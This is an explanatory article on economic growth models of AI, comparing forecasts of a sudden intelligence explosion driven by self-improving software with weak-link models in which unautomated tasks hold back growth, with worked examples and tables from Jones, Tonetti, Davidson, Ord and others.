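# Models of AI-driven growth without a sudden explosion

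## Steady growth, acceleration and explosion in economic models

Economists and AI researchers build models of AI-driven growth to estimate how fast technology and output would rise if machines took over more of the work people do now, including research. Some of these models predict a sudden explosion, or fast takeoff, in which AI capability or output rises so steeply that years of ordinary progress happen in months. This rise is driven mostly by a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design better machines. Other models predict a gradual takeoff, a large acceleration that takes years and becomes visible in the wider economy before it peaks. In a third group, AI raises growth only modestly because something else limits it. All of these models draw on a small body of growth theory, and much of the difference between their predictions comes from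 the values used for a few of its parameters.

### Two percent a year

Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises about twentyfold over the whole period. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a chart in which a 2 percent growth line fits the data well on average, though the Great Depression and the wartime rebound stand out.

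The fit is only rough over shorter periods. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports annual growth of 1.75 percent for 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 percent for 1950 to 1994, with faster growth in the 1950s and 1960s and slower growth after 1970. Still, these variations are small for a period that included electrification, the car and the computer.

This record of steady growth has two possible explanations. Perhaps great inventions do not raise the growth rate, and AI will not either. Or perhaps they kept growth steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The record alone cannot show which is right, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

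### Production functions and substitution

A production function is an equation that gives output from inputs. A common one is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is total factor productivity: output per unit of labour and capital combined. If two economies have the same machines and the same workforce and one produces 10 percent more, its A is 10 percent higher. Statisticians cannot observe A directly. They take the growth of output, subtract the contributions of capital and labour, and attribute the remainder to productivity.

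That remainder is the usual measure of technology, though it picks up other things too. In Italy and Spain it fell for two decades, and Jones reasons in his 2021 survey that those countries can hardly have forgotten ideas; more likely their capital and labour ended up in the wrong firms. For the United States since 1950 he attributes about 0.5 points of the 2 percent to more schooling, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work and 1.3 to productivity. (He states productivity in labour-augmenting units, which gives a higher figure than the usual convention.)

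Each exponent in the equation is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If α is one third, 1 percent more capital yields about a third of a percent more output.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, describes something else: how easily one input replaces another. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by one percent. It appears in the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, production function:

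Y = [a × K^ρ + (1−a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here a sets the weight of each input. Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and capital grows a hundredfold while labour stays fixed. With σ = 2, output rises about thirtyfold. With σ = 1, where the CES function becomes the simpler one above, it rises tenfold. With σ = 0.5, it almost doubles, and it cannot exceed 2 however much capital is added.

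So when σ is below one, the scarce input limits total output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies the formula to tasks instead of inputs and calls the result a "weak link" production function, because the tasks that improve slowly hold back the total. The same formula can describe research, with AI systems and computing power for experiments as the two inputs, and σ matters just as much there.

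### Where ideas come from

In the models that matter here, A rises because people look for ideas. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

Growth models of the early 1990s drew a bold conclusion from this. If each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the stock, then twice as many researchers should mean twice the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that this prediction clashes with the record of the industrial countries and proposed a modified version. Its core is an idea production function, an equation that gives the flow of new ideas from research effort and the ideas already found:

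dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the flow of new ideas per unit of time. L now stands for research labour, and A is the stock of ideas. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow. At lower values the flow less than doubles, because some researchers repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly proportional improvements get harder to find. At β = 0 they do not get harder, and the equation reduces to the earlier models.

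Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ × A^(−β). As A rises, the second factor shrinks whenever β is above zero. A fixed team of researchers therefore achieves slower and slower percentage growth, even if its members are as clever and diligent as ever. To hold growth constant, the first factor has to rise just as fast as the second one falls. This gives the long-run rule

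growth of A = λ × (growth of researchers) / β

Jones estimates that β is roughly 3 for the US economy as a whole if λ is 1, based on evidence that ideas have been getting harder to find. With these values, each time technology doubles, research effort must increase eightfold to keep technology growing at the same rate. Growth of 1 percent a year therefore requires 3 percent more researchers every year. Research employment in the OECD countries, China and Russia combined grew at about that rate from 1991 to 2018.

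Research effort cannot outgrow the population indefinitely while researchers are human, because the share of people who do research has an upper limit. Once the share reaches that limit, only population growth can increase research effort. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of the historical 2 percent growth rate, and that US growth would drift down towards 0.3 percent a year if nothing else changed. On this view, steady growth has come from steadily growing research effort, and AI matters because it might supply research effort that does not depend on the birth rate.

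### Feedback strength

Technology already feeds back on itself in this equation, since A appears on both sides. The feedback strength, E, is the percentage rise in the flow of new improvements caused by a one percent rise in the level of technology, with outside inputs such as human researchers held fixed. When all researchers are human, E is 1−β. At β = 3, E is −2, so each advance makes the next one harder in both absolute and percentage terms.

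AI adds further loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the central one, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and E is the sum of the strengths of all loops. In an invented example, if 1 percent better algorithms raise capability by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.8 percent, the loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to E. If the direct effect of old ideas on new ones contributes another 0.5, E is 0.9.

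Feedback loops can also run through the economy. In one case Jones works out, machines perform a share s of research tasks. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. This adds s to the feedback strength, so E becomes 1−β+s. If β were two thirds, automating more than two thirds of research would raise E above 1. If β is 3, even complete automation of research leaves E at −1.

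In this version, however, people still make all the ordinary goods. Jones finds that growth explodes once machines make these goods too. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the literature, similarly concludes that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

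### Three regimes

What E does is easiest to see in the barest possible equation, with every outside input held constant:

dA/dt = A^E

Let A start at 1, so that technology at first grows at 100 percent a year whatever the value of E. After that, the growth rate is A^(E−1). If E is below one, the growth rate falls as A rises. If E is exactly one, it stays at 100 percent, which is ordinary exponential growth. If E is above one, the growth rate increases as A rises, which makes A rise faster still. Solving the equation gives A = [1 + (1−E)t]^(1/(1−E)) after t years, or e^t when E is exactly one.

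| Time elapsed | E = 0.5 | E = 1 | E = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 18 months | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 2 years | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

The three processes differ greatly after two years, but they are hard to tell apart after six months. At that point all three have risen by more than half, and the highest level is only 14 percent above the lowest.

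No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect a gap of that size. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, is the closest real-world counterpart to A. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of its recent growth across all stages of training, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

The growth rate distinguishes the three processes better than the level does. At six months it is 80 percent a year in the first process, 100 in the second and 133 in the third. But measuring a change in growth means comparing two short intervals, each measured with error. Outside inputs also change in reality. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, so a curve that bends upwards may only reflect more people at work.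 The first year of a boom will therefore probably not be enough to identify the regime.

### One-time speed-ups and self-sustaining acceleration

Fast progress can also come from a single jump in research effort. If λ = 1, a sudden, permanent tenfold increase in research effort in the weakest case in the table, E = 0.5, makes technology initially grow at 1,000 percent a year. Technology reaches 36 after one year instead of 2.25. Without the jump, reaching 36 would have taken ten years.

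Growth still slows, to 167 percent a year by the end of the first year and 91 percent by the end of the second. In the long run, the growth rate returns to what it would have been anyway, but technology remains at a higher level. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect.

Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, and it requires E above one. It can be slower than the boosted process for quite a while. Starting from 1 without any jump, the E = 1.5 process has reached only 4 when the boosted one reaches 36. Both are at 100 after about 1.8 years, and ten weeks later the E = 1.5 process becomes infinite in the model.

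How long a one-time boost lasts depends on β. Jones considers an economy whose technology grows at 2 percent a year, perhaps after a rise in the share of people doing research, while its long-run rate is 1 percent. Half of the extra growth disappears in 14 years if β = 3, but in 203 years if β = 0.2, his figure for computer chips. A level effect can therefore look like permanently faster growth to everyone alive at the time. The effect may also be smaller than one would guess. Jones estimates that tripling the number of researchers worldwide would eventually raise income by a factor of about 1.44.

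Automating research with AI could produce either a one-time jump or an acceleration. A company that replaces its researchers with many more AI systems of fixed quality gets a one-time jump. The jump turns into an acceleration only if the systems' own discoveries keep improving them by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the work. Cunningham and colleagues criticize some writers for treating full automation of AI research as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration, when diminishing returns or a bottleneck could still prevent it.

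E can also change over time. It may exceed one for a while and then fall, either because a component that AI does not improve becomes the bottleneck or because the part that is improving nears a natural ceiling. Growth then accelerates only temporarily.

### Two meanings of explosion

Strictly, an explosion means that some quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in this sense for AI capabilities, and Trammell and Korinek call the equivalent for output a Type II growth explosion. In their Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but output remains finite at every date. This can happen if E falls towards one but stays above it.

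Nobody expects output to actually become infinite. A formula that predicts infinite output by some date has left something out, and some limit will take over before then. In Jones's example, if there is a best possible idea, a fully automated economy reaches it in finite time and then grows only by accumulating more machines.

In the loose sense, an explosion is very fast growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) focuses on technology and describes a century of progress in a decade.

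Either sense can apply without the other. The tenfold jump in research effort produced ten years of progress in one year, although E was only 0.5 and the model never reaches infinity. Conversely, when E is constant and above one, the model reaches infinity after 1/((E−1) × g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With E = 1.5, this takes two years if growth starts at 100 percent a year. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, it takes a hundred years, and growth is still only 4 percent after the first fifty.

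## The case for a sudden explosion

People who expect a sudden explosion think AI research combines fast initial growth with a feedback strength above one. Their argument goes back to Good's 1965 paper, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

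"Unquestionably" is too strong because, as Cunningham and colleagues object, the loop may be too weak to cause an explosion. Good's successors have tried to estimate how strong the loop is.

### The software loop

An old reply to Good is that better AI needs better chips, and chips take years to design and manufacture. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, drop chips from the argument altogether. They hold the stock of hardware fixed and ask how far AI could improve through software alone, meaning model designs, training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools. The loop runs as follows:

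1. AI systems become able to do all the work of an AI company's research staff, from choosing questions to running experiments.
2. The company uses the computers that trained the system to run copies of it. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy, so there can be a great many copies.
3. The copies find better algorithms.
4. Better algorithms make each copy cheaper to run or more capable. The same chips now supply more research, and the process returns to step 3.

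Eth and Davidson estimated that the computers needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected this to rise to many millions of copies within a few years. But the first fully capable systems might be slow. If a system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

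They expect this handicap to fade quickly because they estimate that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training language models and about four for running them. They guess that so much extra research labour might cut the doubling time to a month or two. That would still be only a one-time jump in the pace of progress, and whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to software research.

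### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

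They measure this by r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ord points out that if AI does all the research, research labour equals computing power times efficiency. Efficiency therefore enters the idea production function a second time, and the feedback strength becomes E = 1 + λ − β. Since r equals λ/β, r is above one exactly when E is above one.

Jones's β of 3 for the whole US economy corresponds to an r of only one third. The case for an explosion therefore requires software to be much easier to improve than technology in general. Eth and Davidson think it is, drawing on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI for several kinds of algorithm. The last column below gives these estimates as E, assuming λ = 1.

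| Field | Central estimate of r | E |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Logic-puzzle (satisfiability) solvers | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the inference from such figures: if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns to research are high enough for an explosion once the algorithms themselves do the research.

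Four of the five central estimates are above the threshold, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, where the 90 percent range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting paper authors, which misses any change in their quality. Its figures are also for the cost of training a system, while the toy model is about the cost of running one.

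Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards, because improvements made after the main training run might double it, and new capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure might double it again. Their best guess is an r of roughly 1 to 4. These adjustments are judgements, and the margin above the threshold depends heavily on them. The historical figures also come from years when computing power was growing fast, and Eth and Davidson concede that r could be significantly lower with fixed hardware.

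Suppose the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. With r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the software level in the model becomes infinite in under three months. With r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, each taking longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson put this in the same range as recent progress from software and hardware combined.

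These figures assume no duplicated effort (λ = 1). If λ is 0.5, the threshold is the same but the acceleration is weaker. With r = 3, it then takes nearly five months to reach infinity.

Eventually r must fall, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that the first automated researchers will be close to this limit. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. If people can learn with that little computation, AI training could become at least a hundred times more efficient. The comparison relies on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the distance to the limit as a separate parameter, alongside r, the initial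 speed-up and the diminishing returns to parallel labour.

### A network of research sectors

AI can also do research outside software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a growth model with several research sectors, where progress or automation in one makes research in others more productive. Ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation, but automation activates two loops that counteract this. In the technological loop, advances in different sectors speed each other up. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the drag from diminishing returns.

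Sectors that would not explode alone can explode together. In an invented example, the amount of AI research equals software efficiency times chip quality, and both software and chips have λ = 1 and β = 1.5. If AI automates only software research, E is 0.5 and growth slows. If AI automates chip research too, doubling both technologies quadruples the research effort in each field, so E rises to 1.5 and growth accelerates. The example ignores the time it takes to manufacture new chips, but it shows that a low r for software does not rule out an explosion in a network of sectors.

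Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI automates all software research and 5 percent of research tasks in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output or technology becomes infinite.

The simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, so its six years exclude the time needed to get there. The six-year figure also depends on how fast AI is already improving. The earlier formula for a single loop, 1/((E−1) × g), gives a rough idea of how much. If g is 125 percent a year, which corresponds to the 3.5-fold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency mentioned earlier, an E of about 1.13 is enough for a singularity in six years. If g were the economy's usual 2 percent, E would have to be above 9. A forecast calibrated to recent AI trends therefore starts from a rate of improvement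 reached while computing power and research staff were also growing rapidly.

The result also needs the loops to stay strong as technology advances. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn it "if task automation advances sufficiently fast", but the model cannot show that automation will advance that fast.

### How fast an explosion could be

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the argument from AI to technology in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. Once AI research effort is about as large as human research effort, the total starts to grow at closer to the AI rate. This is the basis for the paper's estimate of a century of progress in a decade. The paper expects mathematics and computer science to speed up more than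 drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

The takeoff forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published in 2025 as part of the AI 2027 scenario is another model of this kind. Ord lists it among recent attempts to model explosive growth from self-improving AI mathematically. In his own paper, he examines a common assumption in such models, that improvement is continuous and each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Real AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute to its successor.

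Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Capability must also grow without bound, but the size of each gain matters little. If generation times can't fall below some minimum above zero, there is no singularity, however large the gain at each step.

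Suppose each new generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. The first takes six months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Capability becomes infinite after a year. Now suppose no generation can take less than one month. The first three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Capability then grows exponentially and never becomes infinite, but it still increases about 4,000-fold every year.

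Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. He sketches an explosion in which growth accelerates as machines replace people in the loop, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then levels off near some ceiling. This forecast has no singularity, but Ord thinks even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

Ord's results also make an explosion harder to recognise. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 looks like the start of a singularity, but growth that kept rising this way would never reach one. Ord counts a measured feedback strength above one as limited evidence for an explosion, since it describes only the range in which it was measured. However, he notes that models of this kind usually track efficiency, which gives more AI researchers of the same quality. Systems that also became more intelligent could do better than these models predict.

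### Why bottlenecks might only cause delay

In the boldest version of the view, every remaining obstacle is a research problem for AI to solve. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a passage in their slides that makes this argument. According to the passage, robotics may take longer and regulation could slow adoption, but once AI can automate AI research, automated engineers could solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything".

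Eth and Davidson give a more specific reason. If AI does 95 percent of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other 5 percent, giving each task 20 times as much human effort as before. If only 1 percent is left to people, each task gets 100 times as much. A fixed set of human tasks would cap the speed-up, but the cap rises as the set shrinks, which is why the pace of task automation matters so much in the model of Davidson and colleagues.

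Other bottlenecks may ease as software improves. More efficient algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments, and they can also shorten the months it takes to train a new model. Eth and Davidson present these as plausible workarounds but accept that the bottlenecks would slow progress. The argument is stronger for obstacles that more thinking can remove than for steps that require some minimum amount of time, as Ord expects most parts of the loop to do.

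### What the view has to assume

A sudden explosion driven by software requires several things to be true at once, and each has its critics:

- **AI can take over all the essential tasks in AI research, or the remainder shrinks quickly.** Weak-link models assume the opposite.
- **Returns to software research stay above the threshold for a long stretch, even with fixed hardware.** Economists who emphasise diminishing returns expect improvements to get harder too quickly for that, although automation in other sectors could make up some of the difference.
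- **More and better AI researchers can make up for scarce experimental compute.** If research needs both in fairly fixed proportions, millions of extra researchers would mostly wait for chips.
- **The loop can get much shorter.** If each generation of AI still takes many months to build and test, improvements have little time to compound.

Economic output would explode only if firms and governments also put new technology to use almost as fast as AI produces it. In models of slow adoption they do not, and some forecasters accept that AI will bring a large acceleration but expect it to take years.

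## Growth limited by the tasks that are not automated

Economists who stress weak links think the tasks left to people could set the pace of growth for decades, because when some things become almost free, people spend their time and money on everything else. Those who expect a sudden explosion see these tasks as a temporary obstacle.

William Baumol described the mechanism in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians half an hour, as it did two centuries ago, while factories have become many times more productive. As factory wages rise, concert halls have to pay musicians more too, or lose them to other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease, and it also applies to teaching, nursing and many other services. It slows growth across the economy, because spending shifts towards the activities whose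 productivity improves least.

In a hypothetical economy, spending is initially split equally between goods and services. Productivity grows by 10 percent a year in goods and not at all in services, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5. Overall productivity growth starts at 5 percent. After 20 years, the price of goods relative to services has fallen by about 85 percent, goods take only 28 percent of spending, and overall growth is below 3 percent. After 50 years, overall growth is below 1 percent because goods have become a small part of the economy, even though their productivity still grows by 10 percent a year.

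Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. In their model, automation moves tasks from people to machines, which counters the cost disease by shrinking the stagnant part of the economy. When a task is automated, the people who did it can move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more labour, while the existing machines are spread over one more task. Growth can explode in this model if AI automates every task in producing goods and finding ideas.

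### What a free task is worth

The most detailed version of the argument comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They ask what would happen if machines could do some set of tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs today, and the inputs to all other tasks stay fixed, output is multiplied by

(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1−s), the same arithmetic as for a journey with several stages. If you eliminate a stage that takes 2 percent of the travel time, the journey takes 98 percent as long, so you can make about 2 percent more journeys in the same time. Any further gain would have to come from shortening the other stages.

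| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of US output. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely good software would therefore raise output by about 2 percent. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than 1 percent. They also consider AI that does all cognitive work for free. They estimate that this work makes up a third of GDP, so at σ = 0.3 output would rise by about 19 percent. As σ approaches one, the gain from even a single free task becomes infinite, so the argument depends on σ being well below one.

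These gains are small partly because the formula holds other inputs fixed. If AI did all cognitive work, a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, the calculation would treat the people who used to do that work as idle. If they instead moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, each remaining task would get 1.5 times as much input, and output would rise by 78 percent instead of 19. The true figure probably lies in between, since people need time to retrain for different work.

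### Why the gain comes late

At σ = 0.5, making the first half of all tasks free doubles output. Raising the share of free tasks from 90 to 95 percent also doubles it. The last few tasks are worth so much because only they limit output once everything else is abundant.

Suppose that each year AI eliminates the cost of tasks that make up 5 percent of today's costs. Output grows by 5 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the tenth, 20 percent in the fifteenth and 100 percent in the nineteenth. In the twentieth year no costly tasks remain, and the formula gives infinite output. For the first decade this economy would look healthy but not revolutionary, even though AI would be advancing as fast as in the final years.

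The late surge depends on automation keeping up its pace to the end. If AI instead automates a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is constant, because each halving of the remainder has the same effect as the last. The two patterns are similar at first but diverge later. If AI automates 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year, 60 percent of all tasks are automated after 18 years, compared with 90 percent if it automates 5 percent of the original total each year.

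Computing is the best-known example of a technology that improved enormously without a matching rise in output. Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. If computers could easily replace other inputs, one would expect the share of income spent on them to grow. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income spent on information technology rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect with σ below one.

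Similar logic applies within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to the many things they do besides reading scans. Automating all of a job lowers wages, but automating three quarters of it can raise the value of the remaining tasks.

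Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026) builds on these examples. He expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he thinks growth will accelerate substantially only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist describes an illustrative calculation from the essay in which AI replaces 50 percent of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. That result matches the free-task formula with a σ of 0.2, which is even more pessimistic than 0.3. Jones also warns that harm may come sooner than the benefits, because someone who uses AI to break one essential link, such as the financial system, can damage the whole chain.

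### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti's paper exists in several drafts. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are from version 0.4, which is dated 29 March 2026 and marked preliminary.

They first try to measure how much past growth came from automation. Their data cover the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017. In the model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A task switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at the task much faster than people do.

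This gives a simple equation:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × gap

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any gains unrelated to automation. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For private business, the baseline is −0.1, the capital share is 0.35 and the gap is 3.6 points, which together give growth of 1.2 percent a year.

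The baseline can be close to zero because the official statistics already subtract the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti think today's college graduates are probably not much better than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

They then calculate how much growth the economy would have lost if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 (or 1987 for the four industries), while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did.

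| Sector | Productivity growth, % a year | Gap, points a year (at least) | Growth lost without new automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50% |

The loss is so large for private business because 73 years of better machines would have made the automated tasks very cheap. Through the cost disease, capital's share of income would then have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent, and further improvements in machines would hardly have mattered. On this account, the US economy grew steadily because it kept automating new tasks.

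The calculation depends on how many tasks firms automated, and no statistical agency records this. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each was automated at different dates. It estimated that the automated share of tasks in private business was about a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. At that rate, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

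The results are very sensitive to the estimated rate of automation. If the true rate was half the estimate, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 for private business and becomes negative for software. The method also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. That is plausible, because tasks such as long calculations are hard for people and easy for machines. But the finding that machines improve much faster than people depends mostly on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks had been automated by 1950, 1960 and so on.

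The estimates also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more in every sector, but by March the minimum was just over 3. The January draft attributed essentially all productivity growth in private business since 1950 to continued automation, compared with 87 percent in the March draft. Both drafts support the same broad conclusion, but the exact numbers remain uncertain.

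### Simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. New ideas improve machines, so firms automate more tasks, and the extra output allows more research. In the model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds up both. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Jones estimates for the whole economy (β = 3).

They simulate two speeds of progress. In the first, machines everywhere keep improving at the pace of the private business sector. In the second, they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Each simulation has three versions of the long run:

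- Machines eventually do every task.
- People do 3 percent of tasks forever.
- The share done by people shrinks towards zero but never gets there. This is the baseline.

If past trends continue, growth starts at 2 percent a year and is still below 3 percent in 2075. The table shows how far income per person in the baseline would be above a constant-growth path. The figures for January and May come partly from slides for talks Jones gave in February and May 2026.

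| Estimate | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% | 55% |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | 35% |
| May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 38% |

The model's three long-run scenarios are practically indistinguishable for 75 years, then diverge. With full automation, growth explodes, but only after about two centuries, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti. If 3 percent of tasks stay human, growth eventually drops to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. In the baseline, growth slowly climbs to 19 percent a year.

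Growth is much faster in the second simulation. It starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These results have changed more between versions than those of the slow simulation. In the March version, income in 2050 was 7.4 times what constant growth would have given. In the newer version that Jones presented on 1 May, it was 23.5 times, and growth reached 13 percent by 2040.

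This simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at twice its historical rate, which amounts to assuming that machines across the economy began to improve like computers in that year. The delay of about 40 years between such a change and the explosion is therefore more useful than the dates themselves.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of all the loops in their model with a number, Φ. It is not the same as the feedback strength E, but it crosses one at the same point. Φ is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. They give an approximation based on measurable quantities:

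Φ ≈ [people's improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)] / initial growth of output

Φ is about 1 when people improve by 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent, σ = 0.3 and output grows by 3 percent (2 percent per person plus 1 percent population growth). The historical automation rate therefore puts the economy almost exactly at the threshold, and modest changes in the inputs can push it to either side. Even above the threshold, with Φ at 2, the remaining human tasks delay an explosion for decades.

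### Growth after the last bottleneck

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do any useful work, including physical work, if given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, moving goods or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, design or the arts, can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth in the rest of the economy.

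Restrepo proves that machines will eventually do all bottleneck work. If people alone did one essential task while computers expanded everything else, the value of that task would keep rising until it was worth automating, however much computing that took. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently, because automating it would bring too little benefit.

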